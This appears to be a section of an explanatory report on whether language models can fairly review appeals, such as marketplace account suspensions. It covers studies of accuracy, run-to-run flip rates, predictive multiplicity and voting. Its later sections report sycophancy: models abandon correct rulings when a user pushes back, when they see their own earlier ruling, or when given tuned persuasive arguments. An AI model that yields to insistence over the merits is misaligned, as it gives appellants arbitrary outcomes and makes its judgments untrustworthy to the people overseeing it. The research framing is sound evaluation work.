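The exam gives much more weight to legal reasoning than to the outcome, so these scores are not accuracy rates. Claude 4 Sonnet reached a largely correct ruling for bad reasons. GPT-4.1 scored higher with a flawed ruling in which it invented a legal problem. An appellant might care more about the outcome, but a model that is right for bad reasons will probably be wrong when the next case differs slightly.

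Karp and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to mark the same three judgments, using criteria from the exam committee's documents and a correct legal analysis. It gave them 88, 90 and 85, so Bielik, which the jury considered hopeless, scored nearly the same as the others. Testing a reviewer model by having another model grade its rulings may therefore be unreliable. The jury members said that they too found the judgments convincing until they read them closely.

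These findings come from one case and three models that are now well out of date, and a late-2026 model would very likely write a better judgment. The jury's comments, as the study reports them, are also contradictory. The jury faulted Claude for naming one judge when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case needed one.

The models did far better on narrow procedural questions, such as when the appellant filed and what fee they paid. On 101 cases, GPT-4.1 was right 98.6% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 98.1% on dates, amounts and similar details. Ordinary code then calculated the deadline, which is a sensible division of labour. But the scores slightly overstate the models' ability. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that classified every appeal as on time would be right 96% of the time on that question. And when an exam case didn't mention a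 requirement, the researchers' system assumed that the appellant had met it, which would be risky with real files.

### Predicting what courts decided

Court records allow much larger tests. In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched 7,351 Chinese first-instance judgments with the rulings on appeal. They gave models the first judgment and any new facts, and asked whether the appeal court had affirmed or reversed that judgment. On 1,000 test cases, half of them reversals, the best system was right 67.24% of the time. It used four copies of the model Qwen3, which identified the issues, looked up the law, predicted the result and wrote the judgment. A single copy scored 61.42%, and guessing would score 50%.

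Real appeals are much less evenly split. In the full collection, courts reversed only 10.7% of judgments. The study doesn't report the best system's accuracy separately for affirmed and reversed judgments. If it were 67.24% for both, then out of 1,000 typical appeals, the system would correctly reverse about 72 judgments and wrongly reverse about 293. About four in five of its reversals would be mistakes, and always affirming would be more accurate by 22 percentage points.

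The models' inputs matter a lot in these tests. Yang and colleagues took the new facts from the appeal court's judgment, so a judge had already decided which new claims to believe. The models were not given the appellant's written argument.

A test on workers' compensation has a similar weakness. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o4-mini, predicted who had won disputed claims before a state commission in North Carolina. The majority prediction matched a human analyst's reading of the outcome in about 86% of 14,225 cases. But the models read the deciding official's findings of fact, which come from the same document as the award. When they read only the list of issues for the hearing, they did much worse, and simpler statistical methods outperformed them. An appeals desk starts with claims and documents, before anyone has found the facts.

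*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) went further in this direction with Indian appeals. Its best model, GPT-4o mini, scored 81.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. The system first extracts the passages in which the appeal court itself decides an issue, then compares them with what the appellant wanted. This is a useful way to sort old judgments, but it tests whether a model can read a ruling and provides little evidence about whether it could decide an appeal.

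An early study of content moderation had more promising results. Nelson and Suzor (2025), in *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, gave GPT-4 a generic prompt and Meta's hate speech policies. It came close to the Oversight Board's decisions and explanations in almost all the cases available at the time. Older classifiers had failed on these hard cases, so the result was an advance. But the study was a small pilot on published rulings, some of which may have been in GPT-4's training data. Nelson and Suzor warn that the results were sensitive to the prompt and might not carry over to unseen content.

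### Results with 2026 models

There is little evidence on how the newest models handle real appeals, so the closest results come from related tasks. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and several open models on first decisions about posts. On randomly chosen posts, most of the set-ups beat the moderation system used by the social network Bluesky. All the models did better with detailed rules than with only the names of the banned categories, and an appeals desk could easily provide such rules. However, appeals include fewer easy cases than randomly chosen posts do, so these results may overstate how well the models would handle them.

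*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It took a project that had scored well and planted seven faults in it, one at a time. Models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 graded each faulty copy. Only one fault, the use of simulated data, lowered the score substantially. This was a single project, and some of the faults may have deserved only a small penalty. Still, a model reviewing appeals has to notice when one document in an otherwise tidy file is wrong, and these graders mostly failed at a similar task.

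### Agreement and correctness

Agreement does tell us something about correctness. Let $h$ be the share of cases in which the human reviewer is right, $m$ the share in which the model is right, and $a$ the agreement rate. When the two give the same ruling, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can differ only through the cases where they disagree:

$$|m-h| \leq 1-a.$$

In Amazon's live results, the system disagreed with the Checkers in about 3% of 136 cases, so its accuracy on those cases was within about 3 percentage points of theirs. If the Checkers were right in 90% of the cases, the system was right in between 87% and 93%. If they were right in 70%, it was right in between 67% and 73%. High agreement is therefore good evidence that a model could do roughly as well as the current staff, provided that the staff ruled without seeing its output. The Amazon study has no data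 on how accurate the staff are.

Later events can expose some mistakes, mainly appeals that were wrongly granted. If Amazon reinstates a dishonest seller, customers will probably complain, but an honest seller who is turned away stops trading on the site and produces no new evidence of honesty. To measure both kinds of error, a company could have experts reinvestigate a random sample of granted and denied appeals without telling them the earlier rulings. This is slow and expensive, which may be why researchers usually measure agreement instead.

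### Evidence that is not in the file

Some errors occur because the file doesn't contain enough information to decide the appeal correctly. Suppose that 100 sellers send in files that look just like Dana's, and that 70 of the wholesalers are real and 30 are made up. From the files alone, the most accurate policy is to reinstate everyone, which is wrong 30 times. If the files really are indistinguishable, a more intelligent model can't improve on this, but calling each wholesaler can reduce the number of errors.

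More reasoning may not improve accuracy much even when the text contains the answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that judge texts against set criteria. Across nine sets of tests, raising their reasoning effort to high changed each model's overall accuracy by no more than half a percentage point.

Software can also damage the evidence in a file. In one example from *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of handwritten engineering homework, the formula $1 + R_6/R_4$ is transcribed as $(1 + R_6)/R_4$. A grader that sees only the transcript would penalise the student for the software's mistake. The researchers added a step that looks for such errors in answers that lost points and then regrades them. If the software can't distinguish a misreading from a student's mistake, a human grader decides. Amazon's system also works from extracted text, so it has the same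 weakness.

A reviewer model therefore needs an option besides upholding and reversing. Karp and colleagues let their model mark an allegation as "undecidable" when crucial facts were missing or contradictory, so that it would not dismiss allegations for lack of information. Amazon's system can similarly request more evidence. A system with such an option could avoid every wrong ruling by never ruling, which would leave appellants' accounts frozen. Amazon's system was not avoiding decisions, since it requested evidence in only 4 of its 136 live cases. But a Checker refused three of those four appeals without waiting for the seller to send more evidence, and the study doesn't report whether those sellers could have supplied it.

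## Would the same appeal get the same ruling twice?

Most appeals would probably get the same ruling twice. In most recent tests, leading models changed fewer than one in ten of their verdicts when researchers ran them again on the same text. But the changes cluster in close cases, which are common in appeals.

Suppose the marketplace's model upholds Dana's suspension on Monday and would reverse it on Tuesday. There are four possible reasons:

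- The model gave a different answer to exactly the same input.
- Dana described her house move in slightly different words.
- The marketplace reworded its instructions to the model, or asked for a score instead of a yes or no.
- The marketplace switched to another model or a newer version.

None of these has anything to do with whether her headphones are genuine. The cause matters because taking a vote across several runs of the model can average out chance, but it can't fix an instruction that biases close cases towards upholding.

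### Flip rate and kappa

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the ruling changes when the model rules on the same appeal again, or when the appeal is altered in a way that should not matter. Researchers calculate it in different ways. Say a model rules on Dana's appeal ten times and upholds the suspension eight times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* would report the share of runs in the minority, which is 20%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, would report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which is 16 of 45, or 36%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, would call the case unstable, as they would if only one run had differed. So the percentages from these studies are not directly comparable.

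A low flip rate can also mislead when nearly all rulings go the same way. In an invented example, a model rules twice on each of 100 appeals.

| | Second run upholds | Second run reverses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run upholds | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First run reverses | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The runs agree in 88 cases, so the flip rate is 12%. But two runs that each upheld 90% of appeals at random would agree in $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

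$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value here reflects that six of the ten appellants who won on the first run would have lost on the second.

### Cases that split real judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, since the models being tested had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The researchers then asked three models from 2024 which party should win, repeating the question 20 times per case with identical text. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero.

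| Model | Cases in which the 20 answers were not unanimous |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |
| o1 (smaller sample, temperature fixed at 1) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

These figures overstate how many rulings would change on a second try, because one differing answer in 20 was enough to make a case unstable. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable cases had nearly unanimous answers. The cases were also much harder than most appeals about a frozen account. The models sided with the actual court only 46% to 54% of the time.

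More worryingly, a legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question found that none of the analyses was unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently. For instance, it found in one run that a restriction on commercial speech was no broader than necessary, and in another that it was too broad. A staff member who checks one such ruling would be unlikely to notice that another run would have reached the opposite result.

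### Newer models, easier cases

Ayyagari had four models from 2025 and 2026 compare chatbot answers, running each model ten times with its version fixed and the temperature at zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between two runs on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 5%. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on roughly 88% of the comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud services round numbers and group requests together, but didn't test this.

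*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, is closer to appeals because it used borderline items, mostly about safety and toxicity. It put nine leading models through three tests that added no new information: repeating the request, adding random characters to the instructions, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over the three, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. (Order can matter in legal cases too, and Suttle and Lillis sensibly randomised it.)

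Other results fall on both sides of this range. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested decision models, which are built to return a choice quickly, and found that they repeated their choice on 96% to 100% of 50 comparisons. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on one benchmark. The two small OpenAI models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* had a flip rate of 13.6%, but they ran at the default temperature and compared answers that the researcher had matched in quality.

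Much of the spread in published flip rates probably comes from how close the cases were. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a decision model called Jev judged the same set of student answers five times and changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of the items. On each of those items, its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. Since people seldom appeal against decisions that are obviously right, an appeals desk should expect flip rates towards the upper end of the published range.

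### Different wording, different version

Lowering the temperature makes repeat runs agree more often, but it can also make the wording of the instructions matter more. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by giving models the same items under 48 differently worded prompts, several times each. For Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced how often two runs with the same prompt disagreed from about 35% to about 0.6%, but increased the disagreement due to wording from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

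Suppose a model upholds Dana's suspension 60% of the time when told to decide whether to "reverse the suspension", and 40% of the time when told to decide whether to "reinstate the seller". At a temperature of zero, the model picks its likelier answer nearly every time, so it nearly always upholds the suspension under the first wording and reverses it under the second. A company that checked its system by running each appeal twice with the same wording would find almost perfect consistency, even though the choice of wording decides Dana's case.

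*The Coin Flip Judge?* also tried a second set of instructions with the same meaning as the first, and the majority answer across runs changed in 5 of 20 tests. The sample is small, and where the runs were almost evenly split, chance alone could have changed the majority answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models also answered questions about the meaning of legal terms inconsistently when the same question was phrased differently. This variation in phrasing is closer to what happens in appeals, since no two appellants would describe the same house move in the same words.

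The answer format can affect which way a model changes its ruling. When someone challenged a verdict in *Jagged Judges*, models that had answered yes or no mostly shifted towards the stricter answer, while models that had given a rating from 1 to 5 mostly shifted towards a more lenient one. These shifts followed pushback rather than a simple repeat of the question. Still, a marketplace that switched from yes-or-no rulings to scores could unintentionally change who wins close cases.

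A new version of a model can also change rulings. Ayyagari had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rank the same ten chatbots, and the two versions ordered about 5 of the 45 possible pairs differently. Ayyagari had planned the same comparison for Gemini, but the cloud platform withdrew the older version during the study. Likewise, if Dana complains six months later, the marketplace may no longer be able to run the model that ruled against her.

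### Equally accurate models that disagree

A model that gives the same answer every time can still be arbitrary. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as an established classifier and ran them on several collections of posts, most of them designed to be difficult.

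At least one version disagreed with another on 34.2% of the posts. In a second family of classifiers, with 16 versions, this happened on 23.9%. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. The versions disagreed more often on posts that had divided human labellers, but they also disagreed on some posts where the labellers were unanimous.

The 34.2% figure counts a post as a conflict even if only one of the 35 versions differed from the rest. On average, two versions disagreed on 8.3% of posts, which is the better estimate of how often replacing one version with another would change the result. These versions were small classifiers based on RoBERTa, a 2019 model, not chat models that read appeals. But choosing between two vendors' chat models poses a similar problem. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), pairs of 2026 language models disagreed on 10% of verdicts.

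Suppose the marketplace has two equally accurate models, one that would uphold Dana's suspension and one that would reverse it, and it happens to deploy the first. The ruling is arbitrary for Dana. The marketplace can't justify it by accuracy, because the other model is just as accurate, and no fact about her shop explains why it chose that model. Running the deployed model again wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would uphold the suspension every time.

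Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who tosses a coin, and argue that it violates fair procedure even when the ruling is correct. Human appeals also involve luck, since Dana might get a strict or lenient reviewer, but if she appeals again she may get a different person. A single deployed model would make the same mistake each time, and probably for every seller whose file looks like hers.

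### How often do people disagree?

In Amazon's live appeals, second reviewers reinstated 35% of the sellers whom first reviewers had rejected. That figure overstates how often two people would disagree about the same file, because the second reviewers often had more evidence. A fair baseline would require two equally qualified reviewers to rule on the same evidence without seeing each other's decisions.

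In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official rules and model answers. The examiners' agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Three leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 0.77.

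All of that gap came from one question. On the ten answers to the other questions, agreement was 0.75 in both groups. The rules didn't specify how to mark an answer that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive statute. On the answers that did this, one examiner gave 1 or 2 marks out of 10 and the other two gave 6 to 8. Most of the models marked like the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one. The models agreed more because nearly all of them handled this omission in the rules the same way, which doesn't show that they marked better. With only 15 answers and three examiners, the exact numbers could easily have been different.

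Experts can disagree a lot about who should win even when they apply the same standards. Akarajaradwong and colleagues recount an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which two separate committees considered the same 166 papers. One committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models and graduate students by showing them pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and counting how often the preference changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, was inconsistent on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, compared with 14.5% and 33.2% for the students. The comparison favours the model because the same model judged both orders, while different students judged each order, so the students' figures also include disagreement between people.

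These results suggest that a good reviewer model would be at least as consistent as human staff working from the same file. That consistency would benefit appellants, whose outcomes shouldn't depend on who is on shift, but it is less useful as evidence that the model's rulings are accurate.

### What voting can fix

The usual remedy for random variation is to run the model several times and take the majority ruling. Let $p$ be the probability that one run gives the model's usual ruling, and assume that the runs are independent. Two runs then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and a majority of five gives the usual ruling with probability

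$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

| One run gives the usual ruling | Two runs agree | A majority of five gives the usual ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 60% | 52% | 68% |

Voting works well in the middle row but helps much less in the closest cases. If a single run gives the usual ruling 60% of the time, it would take about 65 runs for the vote to give that ruling 95% of the time. The tests in *The Coin Flip Judge?* showed the same pattern. On average, 11 votes were enough to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability, but on the hardest questions even 50 votes were not enough.

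A company doesn't have to run every appeal that many times. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) introduces a method that scores every item a few times, then uses the remaining runs on the items whose scores vary most. In tests on chatbot answers, the method needed about half as many runs as the closest practical alternatives for the same worst-case error. An appeals desk could do something similar by running each case three times and adding runs only when the rulings differ. If the rulings still split almost evenly, the model has no consistent answer, and a person should probably decide.

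A system with an even number of votes also needs a rule for ties. If a tie leaves the original decision in place, the appellant loses. This may be defensible for a fraud suspension, but it is a policy choice about who should lose when the votes don't settle the appeal, and the company should make it deliberately.

Voting can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If the model rules correctly on only 40% of runs for an appeal, a majority vote of five runs will be correct 32% of the time. If it misreads the counterfeit rule on every run, all five votes will contain the same error. Voting would still make the process fairer in one respect, because appellants with the same case would more often get the same result, and those who lose would have less reason to file again in the hope of a luckier run.

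### What other models add

A panel of different models can correct some errors that repeat runs of one model can't, if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the majority will be right 90% of the time, the same as a single model.

Real models fall in between. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, 24 of the 500 cases were unstable for all three models, about twice as many as chance would predict but still a small share. More recent models seem to have more in common. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* changed prompts in ways that shouldn't have affected the verdict. When one 2026 model changed its verdict, another also did 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first did not.

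That may be why the measured gains are modest. Feng, Wang and colleagues combined three strong models and found the panel 2% to 7% less inconsistent than the best of the three alone. A panel of weaker models improved by 4% to 13%. Having copies of one model debate each other mostly increased inconsistency, and in one test more than doubled it.

Panels may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for deciding them. Of the predictors that *Jagged Judges* tested, the size of the majority among the nine models best predicted which verdicts would change under pressure. Its average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for how consistently a single model repeated itself. An appeals desk could therefore ask several models for a ruling and send the case to a person when they disagree.

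This would miss cases in which the models agree but thoughtful people would not. On the contested answers in the Thai exam, 22 of the 26 models gave marks in or near the lenient examiners' range. Most panels chosen from those models would have agreed on the answers that divided the examiners, and the desk would have had no signal that a person should review them.

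## Does a better-argued appeal win whatever its merits?

A better-argued appeal is more likely to win, at least when the case is close. Suttle and Lillis found this with every model they tested, even though advocates were assigned to sides at random. The size of the advantage depends on the model, on whether it can check the appellant's claims, and on how the appeal reaches it.

Some of this advantage is fair. Suppose another seller, Marek, has the same file as Dana, with the same jump in sales and suspension. Dana explains in two clear sentences why the counterfeit rule doesn't cover refurbished headphones. Marek writes three angry lines and never mentions the rule. If Dana's point makes the reviewer notice what the rule covers, the appeal has served its purpose, because hearing people is useful only if what they say can help them. But the point is just as true of Marek's shop, so if she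 wins and he loses, it is only because she is better at writing appeals.

### Measuring persuadability

Persuadability is how much a ruling depends on who argued the case when the merits stay the same. To measure it, Suttle and Lillis used 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They wanted cases with no clearly right answer, so that a change of ruling would reflect the arguments rather than the correction of an error.

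GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, sometimes from the facts alone and sometimes with a summary of what the real parties had argued. Together they wrote 1,200 arguments. In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The 20 judge set-ups, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned, gave about 24,000 rulings.

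A judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that even split. If two advocates meet in $n$ trials and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of them, it is

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}.$$

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives $|75-25|/200 = 0.25$. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, which means that the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. It won 66% to 79% when the judges were the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and just over 90% when the judge was DeepSeek's chat model.

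The measure can't fall below zero, so chance alone pushes it up. With roughly 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average. The lowest scores are therefore less impressive than they look, although Suttle and Lillis found all of them statistically significant.

It's hard to say whether skill would matter more or less in ordinary appeals. These cases had divided senior judges, and a good writer should have less influence over a case with an obvious answer. But all four advocates were fluent models working to the same word limit, while real appellants range from people who write two sentences in a second language to businesses with lawyers. The study had no human judges for comparison, so it doesn't show that models are more persuadable than the staff they would replace.

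### Firm judgement or guesswork

A low score can mean that a judge reaches its own decision and sticks to it, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks more or less at random. The formula gives both kinds of judge the same score, although an appeals desk would want the first and should avoid the second.

GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score when it ran with minimal reasoning, and it was probably guessing. When Suttle and Lillis reran trials with the order of the two sides swapped, its ruling changed 58% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. It showed a clear preference for one party in only 40% to 53% of the cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, did so in 80% to 87%, which suggests that it usually formed a view of the case.

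Swapping the order of the two sides changed at least 11% of every judge's rulings, with Gemini 3.1 Pro changing the fewest. Eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured either the first or the second side, while in the others the changes roughly balanced out.

Some of these changes may be random variation between runs rather than effects of order. As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis used the share of runs in which a model departed from its usual answer when it saw no arguments, which was 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. But two runs of such a model can differ up to about 15% of the time, because either run can be the unusual one, so the 11% of rulings that Gemini changed could be random variation. Such variation is less likely to explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 18% of its rulings, because two of its runs without arguments should differ at most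 6% of the time.

In an appeal, the two sides might be the first reviewer's reasons and the appellant's reply. A marketplace could run the model on each case with the sides in both orders, and send the case to a person if the ruling changes. This would take one extra run per appeal.

### When a model reviews its own ruling

Nobody argues against Dana in her appeal, so it more closely resembles Suttle and Lillis's one-sided test than their contest between two advocates. In the one-sided test, a judge first ruled on the facts and the legal question alone. The researchers then gave it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side that had lost. In one version, the judge started afresh, with no sign that it had already ruled. In the other, the argument appeared as a user's reply to the judge's earlier ruling.

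| Judge | Changed its ruling when it started afresh | Changed its ruling when it saw its earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, less reasoning | 18% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, more reasoning | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, less reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek chat | 76% | 59% |

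The merits can't explain the jump from 11% to 55%, because the facts and arguments were the same. In 46% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling only when it could see the earlier one, while in 2% it did so only when it couldn't. GPT-5.1 changed its ruling slightly less often when it could see the earlier one, but its rates were low either way and the difference is less certain.

The marketplace might use one model for both the suspension and the appeal, adding Dana's text to the same conversation. If the model behaves like Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, many sellers will get their shops back just because they objected. If it behaves like GPT-5.1, some sellers with good arguments will lose because the model had already ruled. The marketplace would have to test its own model to find out whether it tends to wrongly reverse suspensions or wrongly uphold them.

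In the second version of the test, the judge both saw its earlier ruling and faced a user who disagreed with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, which would mean it was responding mainly to the user's disagreement. This is consistent with *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which replayed conversations with and without a user's challenge. Without a challenge, the model tended to keep its earlier answer. When the transcript contained a model's less usual verdict, the model switched to its usual one only about half as often as fresh runs would have reached it, and about 40% as often if the verdict came with written reasons. So if the appellant wrote little, an unlucky first ruling would often survive a self-review even if a fresh run would have gone the other way.

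An argument's stated author also affects how much it persuades a model. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong answer and sometimes told them they had written it in an earlier session. When told this, the models abandoned correct answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. A reviewer model might likewise give extra weight to the first decision's reasons if it recognises them as its own.

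It is probably safer to start a new session and give the model the reasons for the first decision as a document in the file, without saying who wrote them. The model needs those reasons because appellants are usually responding to them. In the exam appeals at Gebze Technical University, the model also received the first evaluation. Rerunning those appeals without it would help show whether it affected the new grades.

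### A reply or a comparison

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested the effect of conversation on eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, the researchers took the reasoning of another model that had chosen a different answer, and either sent it to the first model as a user's reply or asked the first model to compare the two answers side by side. About half of the original answers were right. When the original was wrong, the challenge supported the right answer.

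If the original answer stands for the first decision and the challenge for the appeal, the results give both kinds of error.

| How the challenge arrived | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison | 31% | 56% |
| Full reasoning, as a reply | 45% | 66% |
| Only the other answer, with a request to weigh it against the earlier analysis | 16% | 32% |
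| Only "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |

The gap between good changes and bad ones was largest in the side-by-side comparison, at 24.6 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for full reasoning given as a reply and 17.1 for the bare assertion. The advantage is modest, and one model, GPT-4o mini, accepted more challenges side by side than in conversation.

The most striking difference is between the last two rows. Both challenges give an answer without reasons, but the models abandoned 16% of their right answers in one case and 76% in the other. The models may have treated "The answer should be C" as an instruction, since it contained no request to reconsider. That would still be a problem for an appeals desk, because appellants naturally write sentences like "You should reinstate my account".

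Asking a model to weigh a challenge against its earlier analysis isn't a complete remedy, because models asked this way also kept 68% of their wrong answers. Longer reasoning won more often in this study, but quality seemed to matter too. In a sample of 319 disagreements, another model rated successful challenges slightly better than the original answers and failed ones clearly worse.

These models are old now, and multiple-choice questions have more clear-cut answers than appeals do. But the results suggest an easy fix. The marketplace could ask the model to compare the case for upholding with the case for reversing, instead of asking it to respond to Dana.

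### Which claims models give in on

Newer models seldom give in on things they can easily check. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. After each question, a scripted user pushed an answer three times, more firmly each time. When the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

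| Type of question | Model endorsed the pushed answer at the end |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the wrong answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Contested public policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The puzzles came in pairs that shared the same clues and differed only in the question, which was easy in one and hard in the other. Every model gave in more often on the hard question. The rate reached 48% on puzzles with 12 or 16 clues.

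The models mostly gave in when they didn't know the answer. On hard puzzles that a model could reliably solve, it gave in 3.5% of the time. On those it couldn't solve, it gave in 35.5% of the time, following the user, who was the only party who seemed sure. Yang and colleagues then retested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning. Both solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer on a reasoning question.

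Dana's appeal contains all of these kinds of claim. The model can check whether the quantities on her invoice match her listings, so insistence should do little for a seller whose quantities don't match. Deciding whether the refurbished headphones break the rule takes more steps, so extra reasoning should help. The file can't establish whether the wholesaler exists, however much the model reasons. On that question it is like the model that can't solve the puzzle, and it will tend to follow whoever sounds confident.

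The seller's request for a second chance most resembles the personal choices, but 77% is probably too high an estimate for it. Those users wanted support for decisions about their own lives, which they were entitled to make, and agreeing with them is often harmless. A second chance for the seller would also affect her buyers. The results also varied by model, from 39% for Grok 4.3 to more than 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 44% to 25% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%. If a marketplace wants a model to decide who deserves leniency, it should write down the conditions so that the model can check whether a seller meets them.

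The scripted users insisted but gave no real arguments, and a good argument can sway a model more than insistence. Nikeghbal and colleagues waited until each of seven models had answered a question correctly, then gave it a coherent argument for a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 abandoned its correct answer 23.4% of the time. Rates ranged from 17.5% for a mid-sized Qwen model to 97.3% for a small Llama model. The questions came from a standard academic test, and the models again ran without reasoning, so these rates may be higher than they would be at an appeals desk.

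Making arguments longer had no consistent effect. One-sentence arguments succeeded 48% of the time on average and ten-sentence arguments 50%, though two small Qwen models were swayed more by the long ones. But choosing the most effective argument for each question from a pool raised the rate by up to 23.6 percentage points. This is worrying for appeals, because a business that files hundreds of them can learn which wording works, unlike a person with one suspended account.

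Persuasion has the most effect on cases where the model is already undecided. Huang and Zhang used repeated runs to estimate how undecided each model was on 240 short moral scenarios. When a user stated the opposite opinion with mild confidence, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger on scenarios where the model was undecided than on those where its runs all agreed. An appeals desk that reran its cases to find the close ones would find those most easily swayed by persuasion, but it would miss many others that could be swayed. In the three models most affected by stated opinions, scenarios on which every run agreed still accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them.

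In their study, the models that gave way to a stated opinion were mostly different from those that gave way to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points after a stated opinion and by 5 after a mild challenge. An appeal nearly always states the ruling that the appellant wants, so a company that only questions a model's answers when testing it before use could mistake a persuadable model for a firm one.

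### Do emotional appeals work?

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, emotional language persuaded models no more often than plain repetition. When users expressed joy or despair before pushing an answer, or moved from one feeling to another, the models adopted the answer in 13.2% of conversations, compared with 15.0% when users simply repeated it. Logical fallacies, such as appeals to popularity, did no better. Persistence also gained users little, since 84% of the adoptions that lasted to the end had begun right after the first push.

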